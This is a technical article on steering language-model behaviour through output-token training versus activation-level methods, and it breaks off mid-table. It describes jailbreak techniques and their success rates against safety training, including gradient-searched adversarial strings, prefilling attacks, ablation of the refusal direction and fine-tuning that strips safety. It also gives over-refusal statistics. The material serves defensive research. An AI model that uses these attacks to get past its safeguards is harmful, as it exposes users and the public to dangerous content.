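# Controlling a language model through its activations or through its outputs

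## What an objective can act on: tokens or activations

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release such models want them to avoid certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon or agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong. They usually train the model on text to make the answers it ought to give more likely. A developer can also work on the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes on the way from its input to the next token. Research on this second approach is mostly called representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, defines it as manipulating a model's representations (another word for activations) to control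 its behaviour with regard to a concept such as honesty. Text training and representation engineering are alternative ways to control a model, and each has done better in experiments at different times.

### From tokens to activations and back

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of this design, the model first looks up a vector for each input token, its embedding. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, and a second layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position on its own. Both layers read from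 the stream and add their result back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $h_\ell$ for the activation of one token as it enters block $\ell$:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term also depends on the earlier tokens' streams. After the last block, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

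Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what it adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. A change at layer 10 can therefore affect everything computed afterwards. A long answer also takes hundreds of passes through the network, one for each token, and each pass produces another set of activations that the developer can act on.

### Losses, fine-tuning and adapters

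Training needs a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the model is far from what the developer wants. The training program computes the gradient, which shows how each of the model's weights affects that number, and nudges the weights to bring it down. Fine-tuning is this same process applied to a model that has already had its main training. The standard loss for a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$ is

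$$L_{\text{token}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the desired answer. Refusal training in its simplest form uses a harmful request as $x$ and a polite refusal as $y$.

A loss on activations looks much the same but contains no output tokens:

$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta) = \lVert h_{\theta,\ell}(x) - h^{*} \rVert^2$$

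To train on activations, the developer has to supply a target vector $h^{*}$. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes activation consistency training (ACT), in which the target for a manipulative prompt is the activation that the original model computes for the same request without the manipulative wording.

Either loss can train all the weights, but many developers train a small add-on instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA*. It freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it: $W = W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For GPT-3, which has 175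 billion weights, using a rank of 4 on some of the attention matrices cut the size of a saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In later experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of the sort developers use after the main training, provided the adapter was not confined to the attention layers. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some settings it also fell behind when each training step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not close that gap. Hu and colleagues call their method agnostic to the training objective. A developer can train the same adapter with a token loss or an activation loss, so knowing that a model was trained with LoRA doesn't help identify which loss was used.

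### Where the loss applies and where the change goes

People often speak of "training the internals" as if it were one choice, but it combines two. The developer decides what to compute the loss on, and separately decides what to alter. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make the separation easy to see. A layer that computes $Wh + b$ changes its output by

$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

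when someone edits its weights and bias, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ setting the strength. Fine-tuning and LoRA work through the first term, which depends on the input $h$. A steering vector, a fixed direction added to the activations while the model runs, is just the second term, and so it adds the same thing whatever the text. Xu and colleagues trained all three forms on two models with 7 and 9 billion weights, using the same two objectives for each, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a preference-based loss. As they turned up the strength, the curves came out very similar. The targeted tendency grew and then levelled off, while the coherence of the text declined. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a related equivalence between editing weights and editing activations, though only to first order, and it may fail when the changes are large.

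Sorted by the two choices, the main methods look like this:

| Method | What the loss applies to | What the developer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Tokens | Weights |
| Steering vectors | Often no loss at all, since averaging activations can supply the direction; sometimes tokens | Activations at run time |
| Representation rerouting | Activations | Weights |
| Latent adversarial training | Tokens | Weights, while an optimiser disturbs the activations during training |
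| Activation consistency training | Activations | Weights |

Representation rerouting, the "circuit breaker" method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), trains a model so that its activations on harmful text become orthogonal to their original values. Latent adversarial training, as used in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), is a hybrid that perturbs the activations to provoke bad outputs but applies the loss only to the outputs. The perturbations end with training, and only the new weights remain. Because the loss never applies to the activations, a success for this method is not evidence for activation losses.

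### Why act inside the model, and why not

The argument for acting on activations starts from the fact that no developer can list every way to make a harmful request. An attacker can wrap the request in a role-play, translate it, or attach a string of nonsense that happens to work. Zou and colleagues argue that the activations from which a model produces a harmful answer do not depend on which attack was used. If so, a developer who disrupts those activations needs a good sample of harmful outputs but can ignore the inputs. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that a model's later activations represent the vast number of possible inputs in a compressed and more abstract form, so failures that are hard to find by searching over text may be easier to provoke by disturbing the activations. A disturbance can also reach activations that no real input produces, which extends the training beyond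 the failures anyone has found.

Some evidence supports the worry behind this argument. Zou and colleagues tested a version of the Mistral 7B model that other researchers had trained against one particular attack, a gradient-based search for adversarial strings. That attack succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, but a different one, which reuses prompts written by another language model, succeeded on 68.7%. The average success rate over ten test conditions, including one with no attack, was 31.7%, compared with 9.8% for a Mistral model with rerouting. The two models differ in more than the defence, so the gap only roughly indicates how the defences compare. The results also date from 2024 and cover single-turn conversations, and an attack designed to get around rerouting is a harder test.

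How widely the argument applies depends on whether there is a single harmful process to disrupt. When Zou and colleagues trained separate circuit breakers on six categories of harm, each worked best on its own category. Training on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, generalized less well to the others than training on a broad one, such as illegal activities. The process seems to be shared more across attacks than across kinds of harm, so a developer still has to decide which harms to cover.

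The case for token losses is simpler, because they directly measure what the developer cares about, the model's output. An activation target is a proxy that relies on the further assumption that moving the activations to the target will produce the right words, and that assumption can fail. When Irpan and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 4B on output tokens to give the same answer whether or not the user had suggested a wrong one, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart. Training on the activations instead brought them closer together but hardly lowered the token loss. Both methods made the model less likely to echo the user, so the improvement evidently did not require closer activations.

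Irpan and colleagues expected activation training either to prove too difficult or to clearly beat token training. They report that neither happened, and that activation training did slightly better at best. Most later comparisons had similar results. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried to stop a model from producing distressed-sounding replies after repeated rejection. Token training nearly eliminated these replies, but all three activation-level versions made them more common than before. On sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), however, a version that matched attention patterns beat the token version by a wide margin.

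A token loss specifies the behaviour exactly, but only for the prompts in the training data. For any other prompt, the developer relies on generalisation, just as with an activation loss. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often adds a thin, removable "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Even when token training is the better way to specify a behaviour, an attacker may still be able to recover the underlying ability.

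### What to decide before choosing a method

The choice of objective depends first on the behaviour to prevent, because that determines what training data a developer can collect. Rerouting suits content that a model should never produce, such as synthesis instructions for a nerve agent, because a developer can collect examples of the text. It is poorly suited to sycophancy, because the same sentence, such as "yes, the answer is B", can be right for one question and wrong for another. Consistency training handles sycophancy, but only if the model already behaves well without the misleading cue. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data to keep only prompts that met this condition.

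To preserve the model's other behavior, developers usually mix in a retain set, harmless data on which the model should stay as it was, and then check general ability on benchmarks. One benchmark is not enough, because scores can move in opposite directions. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that one steering method lowered the average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 65.9% to 61.6%, while the score on programming problems went up.

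Then there is the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy published by NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST's list of capabilities runs from sending queries to control over the model or its training data. For the methods here, four levels of access matter:

- Text only. The attacker writes prompts and reads replies. Some services also let the caller write the opening words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling.
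- Gradients. The attacker can compute how a change in the input shifts the probability of a chosen answer, and can use this to search for effective strings.
- Activations. The attacker can alter the vectors while the model runs, for example by removing the direction associated with refusal.
- Weights. The attacker can fine-tune the model, or leave out any steering vector that the developer meant to apply.

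Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all four kinds of access. Someone limited to text may still benefit from gradients, because strings found using an open model's gradients sometimes work on a closed model.

Zou and colleagues found large differences between attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small refusal-trained model from 2024. It gave harmful answers to 12.4% of harmful requests with no attack, 18.7% when another language model rewrote the prompts, 44.5% under a gradient-based search and 91.2% when the attacker altered its activations. Prefilling reached 84.9%, so a text-level attack can succeed more often than one that needs gradients. Casper and colleagues disturb activations during training to prepare the model for unforeseen inputs, and they state that an attacker who can alter activations is outside their threat model.

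### Attack success rate and over-refusal

All of these percentages are attack success rates (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer}}{\text{harmful requests tried}}$$

A classifier or another language model usually judges the answers. The rate of harmful answers is easy to game on its own, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Its counterpart is over-refusal, which is how often the model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A model that refuses nothing scores zero on over-refusal, so that measure is just as easy to game alone.

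Guan and colleagues show both traps in one experiment, averaged over three models. Before any intervention, a well-known role-play attack succeeded 41.1% of the time and over-refusal was 20.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a token-level method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, cut attack success to 2.7% but raised over-refusal to 27.7%. One of the steering methods kept over-refusal at 21.7% but barely reduced attack success, to 40.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned the DPO models on ordinary harmless data. Over-refusal fell to 17.5%, which would look like an improvement if it were the only measure, but attack success rose back to 43.6%.

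Comparisons that measure both safety and helpfulness often show a tradeoff between them. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Irpan and colleagues measured a lower attack success rate after token training than after activation training (5.7% versus 38.1%), but the token-trained model also answered fewer harmless lookalike requests (75.5% versus 88.3%). The harmless set had only 191 prompts and the error margins overlap slightly, so the loss in helpfulness is less certain than the gain in safety. These tests also record only whether the model refused, so a model that replied to harmless questions with gibberish could pass. This is a concern for methods that scramble activations.

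Over-refusal rates from different test sets also can't be compared directly. Zou and colleagues report 6.2% for Llama-3 with rerouting on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations in which few requests look dangerous. Guan and colleagues used XSTest, whose requests are written to look dangerous, and even their unmodified models refused a fifth of them. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in their retain set, so it was no longer a fair test of their model. The cleanest design holds either over-refusal or attack success fixed and compares the other. Zou and colleagues did this when they compared rerouting with a classifier that reads activations and halts harmful answers. They set the classifier's threshold so that both methods had about the same false-alarm rate on WildChat, then compared attack success.

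## Training on output tokens

Supervised refusal training applies the cross-entropy loss from the previous section to harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer collects the requests, writes the refusals or has another model generate them, and adds a retain set of ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones for three epochs. Token-based consistency training uses the same loss, with the model's own answer to a cleaner prompt as the target.

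A small invented example shows what the loss does. The target refusal is "I cannot help", and each word counts as one token.

| Target token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| cannot | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.96 | 0.041 |
| help | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 3.612 | | 0.156 |

Each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Before training, the first token accounts for 83% of the total loss, because once a text begins "I cannot", it will probably continue as a refusal. The gradient is similarly uneven. The upward push on each target token's score equals one minus the token's probability, which is 0.95 for "I" and 0.10 for "help".

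The loss also has no term for answers that begin differently from the training answers. If training reduces how often the model starts with "Sure" from 90% to 5%, the model may still be as likely as before to continue the same way when it does start with "Sure".

### Training against the bad answer

A developer can also lower the probability of a harmful answer directly. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, pairs two losses for this purpose. With $x$ as the attack prompt, $r$ as a fixed refusal and $t$ as the text the attacker wants:

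$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - P_\theta(t \mid x)\bigr)$$

The toward loss is ordinary refusal training. The away loss is 2.30 when the model gives the attacker's text $t$ a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long text already has a probability close to zero, and the away loss has little effect on it. In practice $t$ tends to be a short affirmative opening, so this loss, too, acts mainly on how the answer begins.

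Preference methods compare two answers. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its own answers score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to optimise the same objective without the reward model. The developer samples two answers to each prompt, has someone mark the better one ($y^+$) and the worse one ($y^-$), and minimises

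$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the data. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the model to that copy. The gradient raises the better answer and lowers the worse one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

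The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. The loss starts at 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probability of the better answer drops by 1 and that of the worse answer by 5, the loss falls to 0.513, even though the better answer is only 37% as likely as before. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), this effect made models refuse less often after DPO on a dataset meant only to teach refusal. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training that made one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and harmful answers became more likely. The obvious precautions are to pair refusals with answers that comply and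 to log the probability of the preferred answers during training.

### R2D2: training against a moving attack

All of these methods can run on a fixed set of prompts. *HarmBench* also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which generates new attacks while it trains. Its attacker is GCG, a gradient-based search for adversarial strings. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one string against a model with 7 billion weights, far too long to start afresh at every step, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 strings and improves them a little at a time:

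1. Draw eight strings from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the current model.
2. Compute the toward and away losses on the updated strings.
3. Add a cross-entropy loss on ordinary conversations and update the weights.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool.

The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 processors. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. Conversational quality was modestly lower, with a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench compared with 6.5 for a similar Mistral model. The model became more robust to every attack in the benchmark, but it improved less against those least like GCG, such as prompts that another language model writes and refines. The adversarially trained Mistral model that Zou and colleagues compared with representation rerouting came from R2D2, a method now mostly of historical interest, and it showed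 the same weakness.

### The shallow-alignment hypothesis

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a common cause for many of these failures. They argue that refusal training mostly changes the model's probabilities over the first few tokens of its answer and leaves the rest nearly as it was. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token, then

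$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the left side close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor, which governs what the model writes after it has started a harmful answer, can stay the same.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Gemma models with 7 billion weights. They first took the base models, which have had no safety training, and forced their answers to open with a stock refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. So a model can look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

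To test whether safety-trained models had taken this shortcut, they fed each trained model and its base version the same harmful answers and used KL divergence to measure how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. They also prefilled the trained Llama-2 model's answer with the opening of a harmful one. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five prefilled tokens and only 57.0% with 40.

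Ordinary training data does little to teach the model anything deeper. People don't write examples that begin to comply and then refuse, and in RLHF a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad beginnings that the reward model would penalize. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to gradients that concentrate on early tokens, the same imbalance as in the worked example. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) instead attributes it to the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written, and argues that this tendency also creates weaknesses beyond the opening.

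The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose stays at the output level and changes only the data. In a "safety recovery example", the context holds a harmful request and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and the target is a refusal:

$$L_{\text{recover}} = -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples and used the original model's answers to harmless instructions as the retain set. Prefilling attacks then succeeded 2.8% of the time with five tokens and 4.5% with 40 tokens. That test closely resembles the training data, so the result for GCG is more informative. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another, so it still worked on almost one request in five. General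 helpfulness hardly changed. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the retrained model's safety training.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" proposes a different loss for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. The loss keeps the probabilities of the first five output tokens close to the original model's. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 88.9% with the standard loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. This protects a model only while the company controls the training, because someone who has the weights can use the standard loss.

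More recent work suggests that the order of training data matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran DPO in stages and measured how strongly the trained models suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Suppression averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

### Prefilled answers in 2026

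Prefilling was already a known attack in 2024, so model developers had time to respond. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested whether they had. The attacker ran an open-weight model but did not change its weights or compute gradients. The researchers tried 23 strategies, each in five variants, on 50 models. The 179 requests mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as successful only if two separate judge models agreed.

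The best single prefilling strategy for each model succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests for five of six large recent models, all except Qwen3-Next Thinking. Attackers who could try every strategy on a request succeeded close to 100% of the time on nearly all models, and 75% of the time on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Because this gives them 115 tries, the result should be compared with 115 tries without prefilling. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests in that baseline, so prefilling explains only a small part of its result. Most of the other large models gave harmful answers to far fewer requests without prefilling than with it. Bigger models within a family were generally no safer than smaller ones.

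These results extend those of Qi and colleagues to newer models, many of which reason at length before they answer. Reasoning helped some of them resist the attacks. When the attacker's text stood at the start of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, even the full set of strategies succeeded on only 25% of requests. Suppressing the reasoning raised the success rate to at least 99%, but also made the model much worse at mathematics. An opening tailored to this model reached 92.2% and reduced its ability only slightly. Other reasoning models often wrote out the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, and the researchers counted those cases as successful attacks.

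The study relied on automated judges and did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct. It also did not include the Llama-2 model with recovery training, so the effectiveness of that training against 23 strategies is unknown.

A model can continue a harmful answer even while its activations indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this signal grows clearer as the answer gets longer, provided one re-inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the activations there. The signal is much weaker at the generated words. If this holds widely, shallow training fails to connect recognising harm with stopping.

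### Routing shortcuts in mixture-of-experts models

A token loss does not specify which weights should change, and in some models there is an easy way to lower it. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suspected that fine-tuning all the weights trains the router to send harmful prompts away from the experts that produce harmful answers, and leaves those experts largely unchanged.

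The researchers tested this on OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer. They recorded which experts the original model used while reading each attack prompt, then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same ones. The figures are harmlessness rates, the share of attacks that did not produce a harmful answer.

| Type of attack | Original model | Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned, original routing | Share of the gain undone |
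| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obfuscated text | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 73% |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 51% |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 59% |

The model stayed safer than the original in every row, although Liang and colleagues call this result a collapse. Between half and three quarters of the safety gain depended on routing, and the rest remained.

Their alternative finds the experts that are more active during successful attacks than during refused versions of the same requests. It first freezes the router and trains only those experts on refusals, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It then trains the router to treat attack prompts like plainly worded ones. This model kept a harmlessness rate of 0.94 to 0.96 under the original routing. The comparison favours it somewhat because its routing had barely changed, so the test disturbed it less. An attack that searched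 for prompts avoiding the repaired experts gives better evidence. It succeeded 60% of the time against the fully fine-tuned model and 12% of the time against the targeted one.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, full fine-tuning also caused more over-refusal than targeted training. The original model refused 5% of the XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones but are harmless. After targeted training it refused 9% to 24% of them, depending on the attacks in the training data, and after full fine-tuning it refused 50% to 97%.

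### How the training method shapes refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether training with different output losses produces the same refusal mechanism. They trained three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. The first two results columns show attack success rates on two sets of jailbreak prompts, and the last shows over-refusal on XSTest, all in percent.

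| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
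| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Plain SFT had the highest over-refusal in all three models and, apart from a tie on Qwen3's WildJailbreak score, the highest attack success of the trained versions. ORPO blocked the most attacks, but it needs pairs of answers and so was trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, which could partly explain its lead. The two SFT versions are easier to compare. Adding reasoning clearly helped on StrongREJECT and over-refusal but did little on WildJailbreak. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) also recommend training on reasoning, arguing that ordinary alignment teaches models to reject prompts without working out why they are harmful.

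Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after training on reasoning data. In Llama and Qwen, the difference was largest in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning training.

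They then steered the trained models by adding this direction to the activations. Steering at the most effective layers lowered Gemma's WildJailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points after reasoning training and by 8 points after plain SFT, with little effect on its accuracy on exam questions. On Llama, strong steering reduced exam accuracy to zero after SFT and ORPO and to 4% after reasoning training. Guessing would give about 25%, so these models had evidently stopped producing usable answers. How well steering can adjust refusal after training therefore depends on the training method and at least as much on the model.

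By contrast, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that across four model families, all but one of the training methods tested left the refusal vector from an earlier SFT checkpoint working as before. The two findings may be compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues started from base models, which had no trained refusal mechanism to preserve.

When a model reasons before answering, its written reasoning contributes to its refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that steering reversed 39% of refusals in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with its reasoning held fixed, 70% with the reasoning deleted, and 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering.

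### Combined attacks on a model trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might generalise better than training a model to copy written refusals, because it scores the model's own answers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, April 2026) tested how well it generalises in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and taught to reason about safety before answering. The attacks used only text prompts and combined up to three well-known ways of framing a harmful request. Their reported success rate rose from 14.3% with one framing to 71.4% with the combination.

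Those percentages are one and five out of seven categories of harm, not shares of the 70 prompts. One pair of framings did as well as all three together, and another pair reached only three categories. Shida and colleagues think the combined task overloads the model's safety reasoning, but they measured nothing inside the model. The study is too small to support a general failure rate, but it gives one case in which resistance to a framing on its own did not carry over to a mixture.

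### Signs that output training has gone wrong

A test that only changes the requests can easily miss failures on unseen framings. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single type of attack, harmlessness reached 1.00 against that type but only 0.00 to 0.50 against the other two. Yet OLMoE, trained on all three types, scored 0.87 to 0.99 on new harmful requests in the same framings. A developer should therefore keep whole families of attack out of the training data and test combinations of framings that the model resists individually.

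To measure over-refusal, the developer gives the model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, before and after training, and compares the refusal rates. The judge has to detect refusals, which a harmfulness classifier does not do. On the SFT version of Gemma, Nguyen and colleagues measured 36.0% over-refusal by matching refusal phrases but 0.0% with the classifier LlamaGuard-3, because a needless refusal is safe text.

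Counting refusal phrases can also overcount refusals, because a model may refuse and answer in the same reply. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models that read images to decline questions the image could not settle. After SFT and ORPO, they declined 84% to 95% of such questions, but about a third of one model's responses mixed a refusal with an answer. Evaluators therefore have to judge the whole output, including any reasoning the user can see.

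Prefilling at several lengths tests for shallow alignment, but one stock opening is not enough. Struppek and colleagues found that a generic affirmative opening succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across six models, while the strongest strategy averaged 73.7%. A developer who still has the base model can also repeat the per-token comparison on harmful answers to see how soon the two models become similar. For a mixture-of-experts model, replaying the original routing is also useful. This test should include some harmless prompts, because forcing a model onto unfamiliar routes could damage its answers for reasons unrelated to safety.

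## Steering: changing activations while the model runs

Steering needs no retraining, because it only adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. A developer can change the vector's strength from one request to the next or switch it off. Steering also needs little data. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have built vectors from as few as 12 prompts, though some used more than 1,000.

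### Making a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They run the model on two contrasting prompts, record the activations at one layer and subtract one set from the other. They multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength of the effect, then add it to the input of the same layer when the model processes a new prompt. Intervening in the middle layers worked best.

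Two prompts usually differ in more than the intended trait, for example in topic or wording, and the subtraction keeps all of those differences. Later methods therefore average over many examples. If $P$ holds activations from texts that show the trait and $N$ holds activations from texts that do not, the difference of means and the steered activation are

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

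where $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. One popular version, contrastive activation addition, uses multiple-choice questions. The developer appends the letter of the answer that shows the trait, then the letter of the opposite answer, and reads the activation at that letter each time. The two texts differ in a single token, so most of what is irrelevant cancels out.

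*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider field its name. Its technique for finding directions is linear artificial tomography (LAT). As *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the developer pairs activations at random, subtracts one from the other in each pair, scales each difference to length one and takes the direction along which the differences vary most. The technique is unrelated to latent adversarial training, which is also abbreviated LAT.

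Developers search for the right layer and strength because no formula gives them. Siu and colleagues tried layers between 25% and 80% of the way through the model. In their standard setting, they discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Strengths don't carry over between models, because activations differ in size. For this reason, Li and Kasneci (2026) halved the multiplier for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*.

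### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and a developer wants more cheerful replies. Two cheerful texts give the activations (5, 0) and (3, 2), and two neutral texts give (0, 4) and (2, 6). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 5), and subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector (3, −4). A new prompt has the activation (1, 6).

| Strength | Steered activation | Position |
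| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 6) | Near the neutral examples |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 4) | In between |
| 1 | (4, 2) | Near the cheerful examples |
| 3 | (10, −6) | Far from all the examples |

At strength 3, the later layers receive values unlike any in the examples, which may be why strongly steered models produce incoherent text. The right strength also depends on the input. A prompt already at (4, 1) would move to (7, −3) at strength 1, well past the cheerful examples.

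The vector also changes both numbers, although the developer cares only about cheerfulness. If the model uses the second number for something else, steering will disturb that too. Averaging can't separate the two numbers, because they always change together in these examples.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to steering a model is to ask it for what one wants. AxBench made the first large comparison of the two approaches. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and generated 144 training examples for each. They then tested how well each method could get Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the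 three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | What it does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by another language model | 0.894 |
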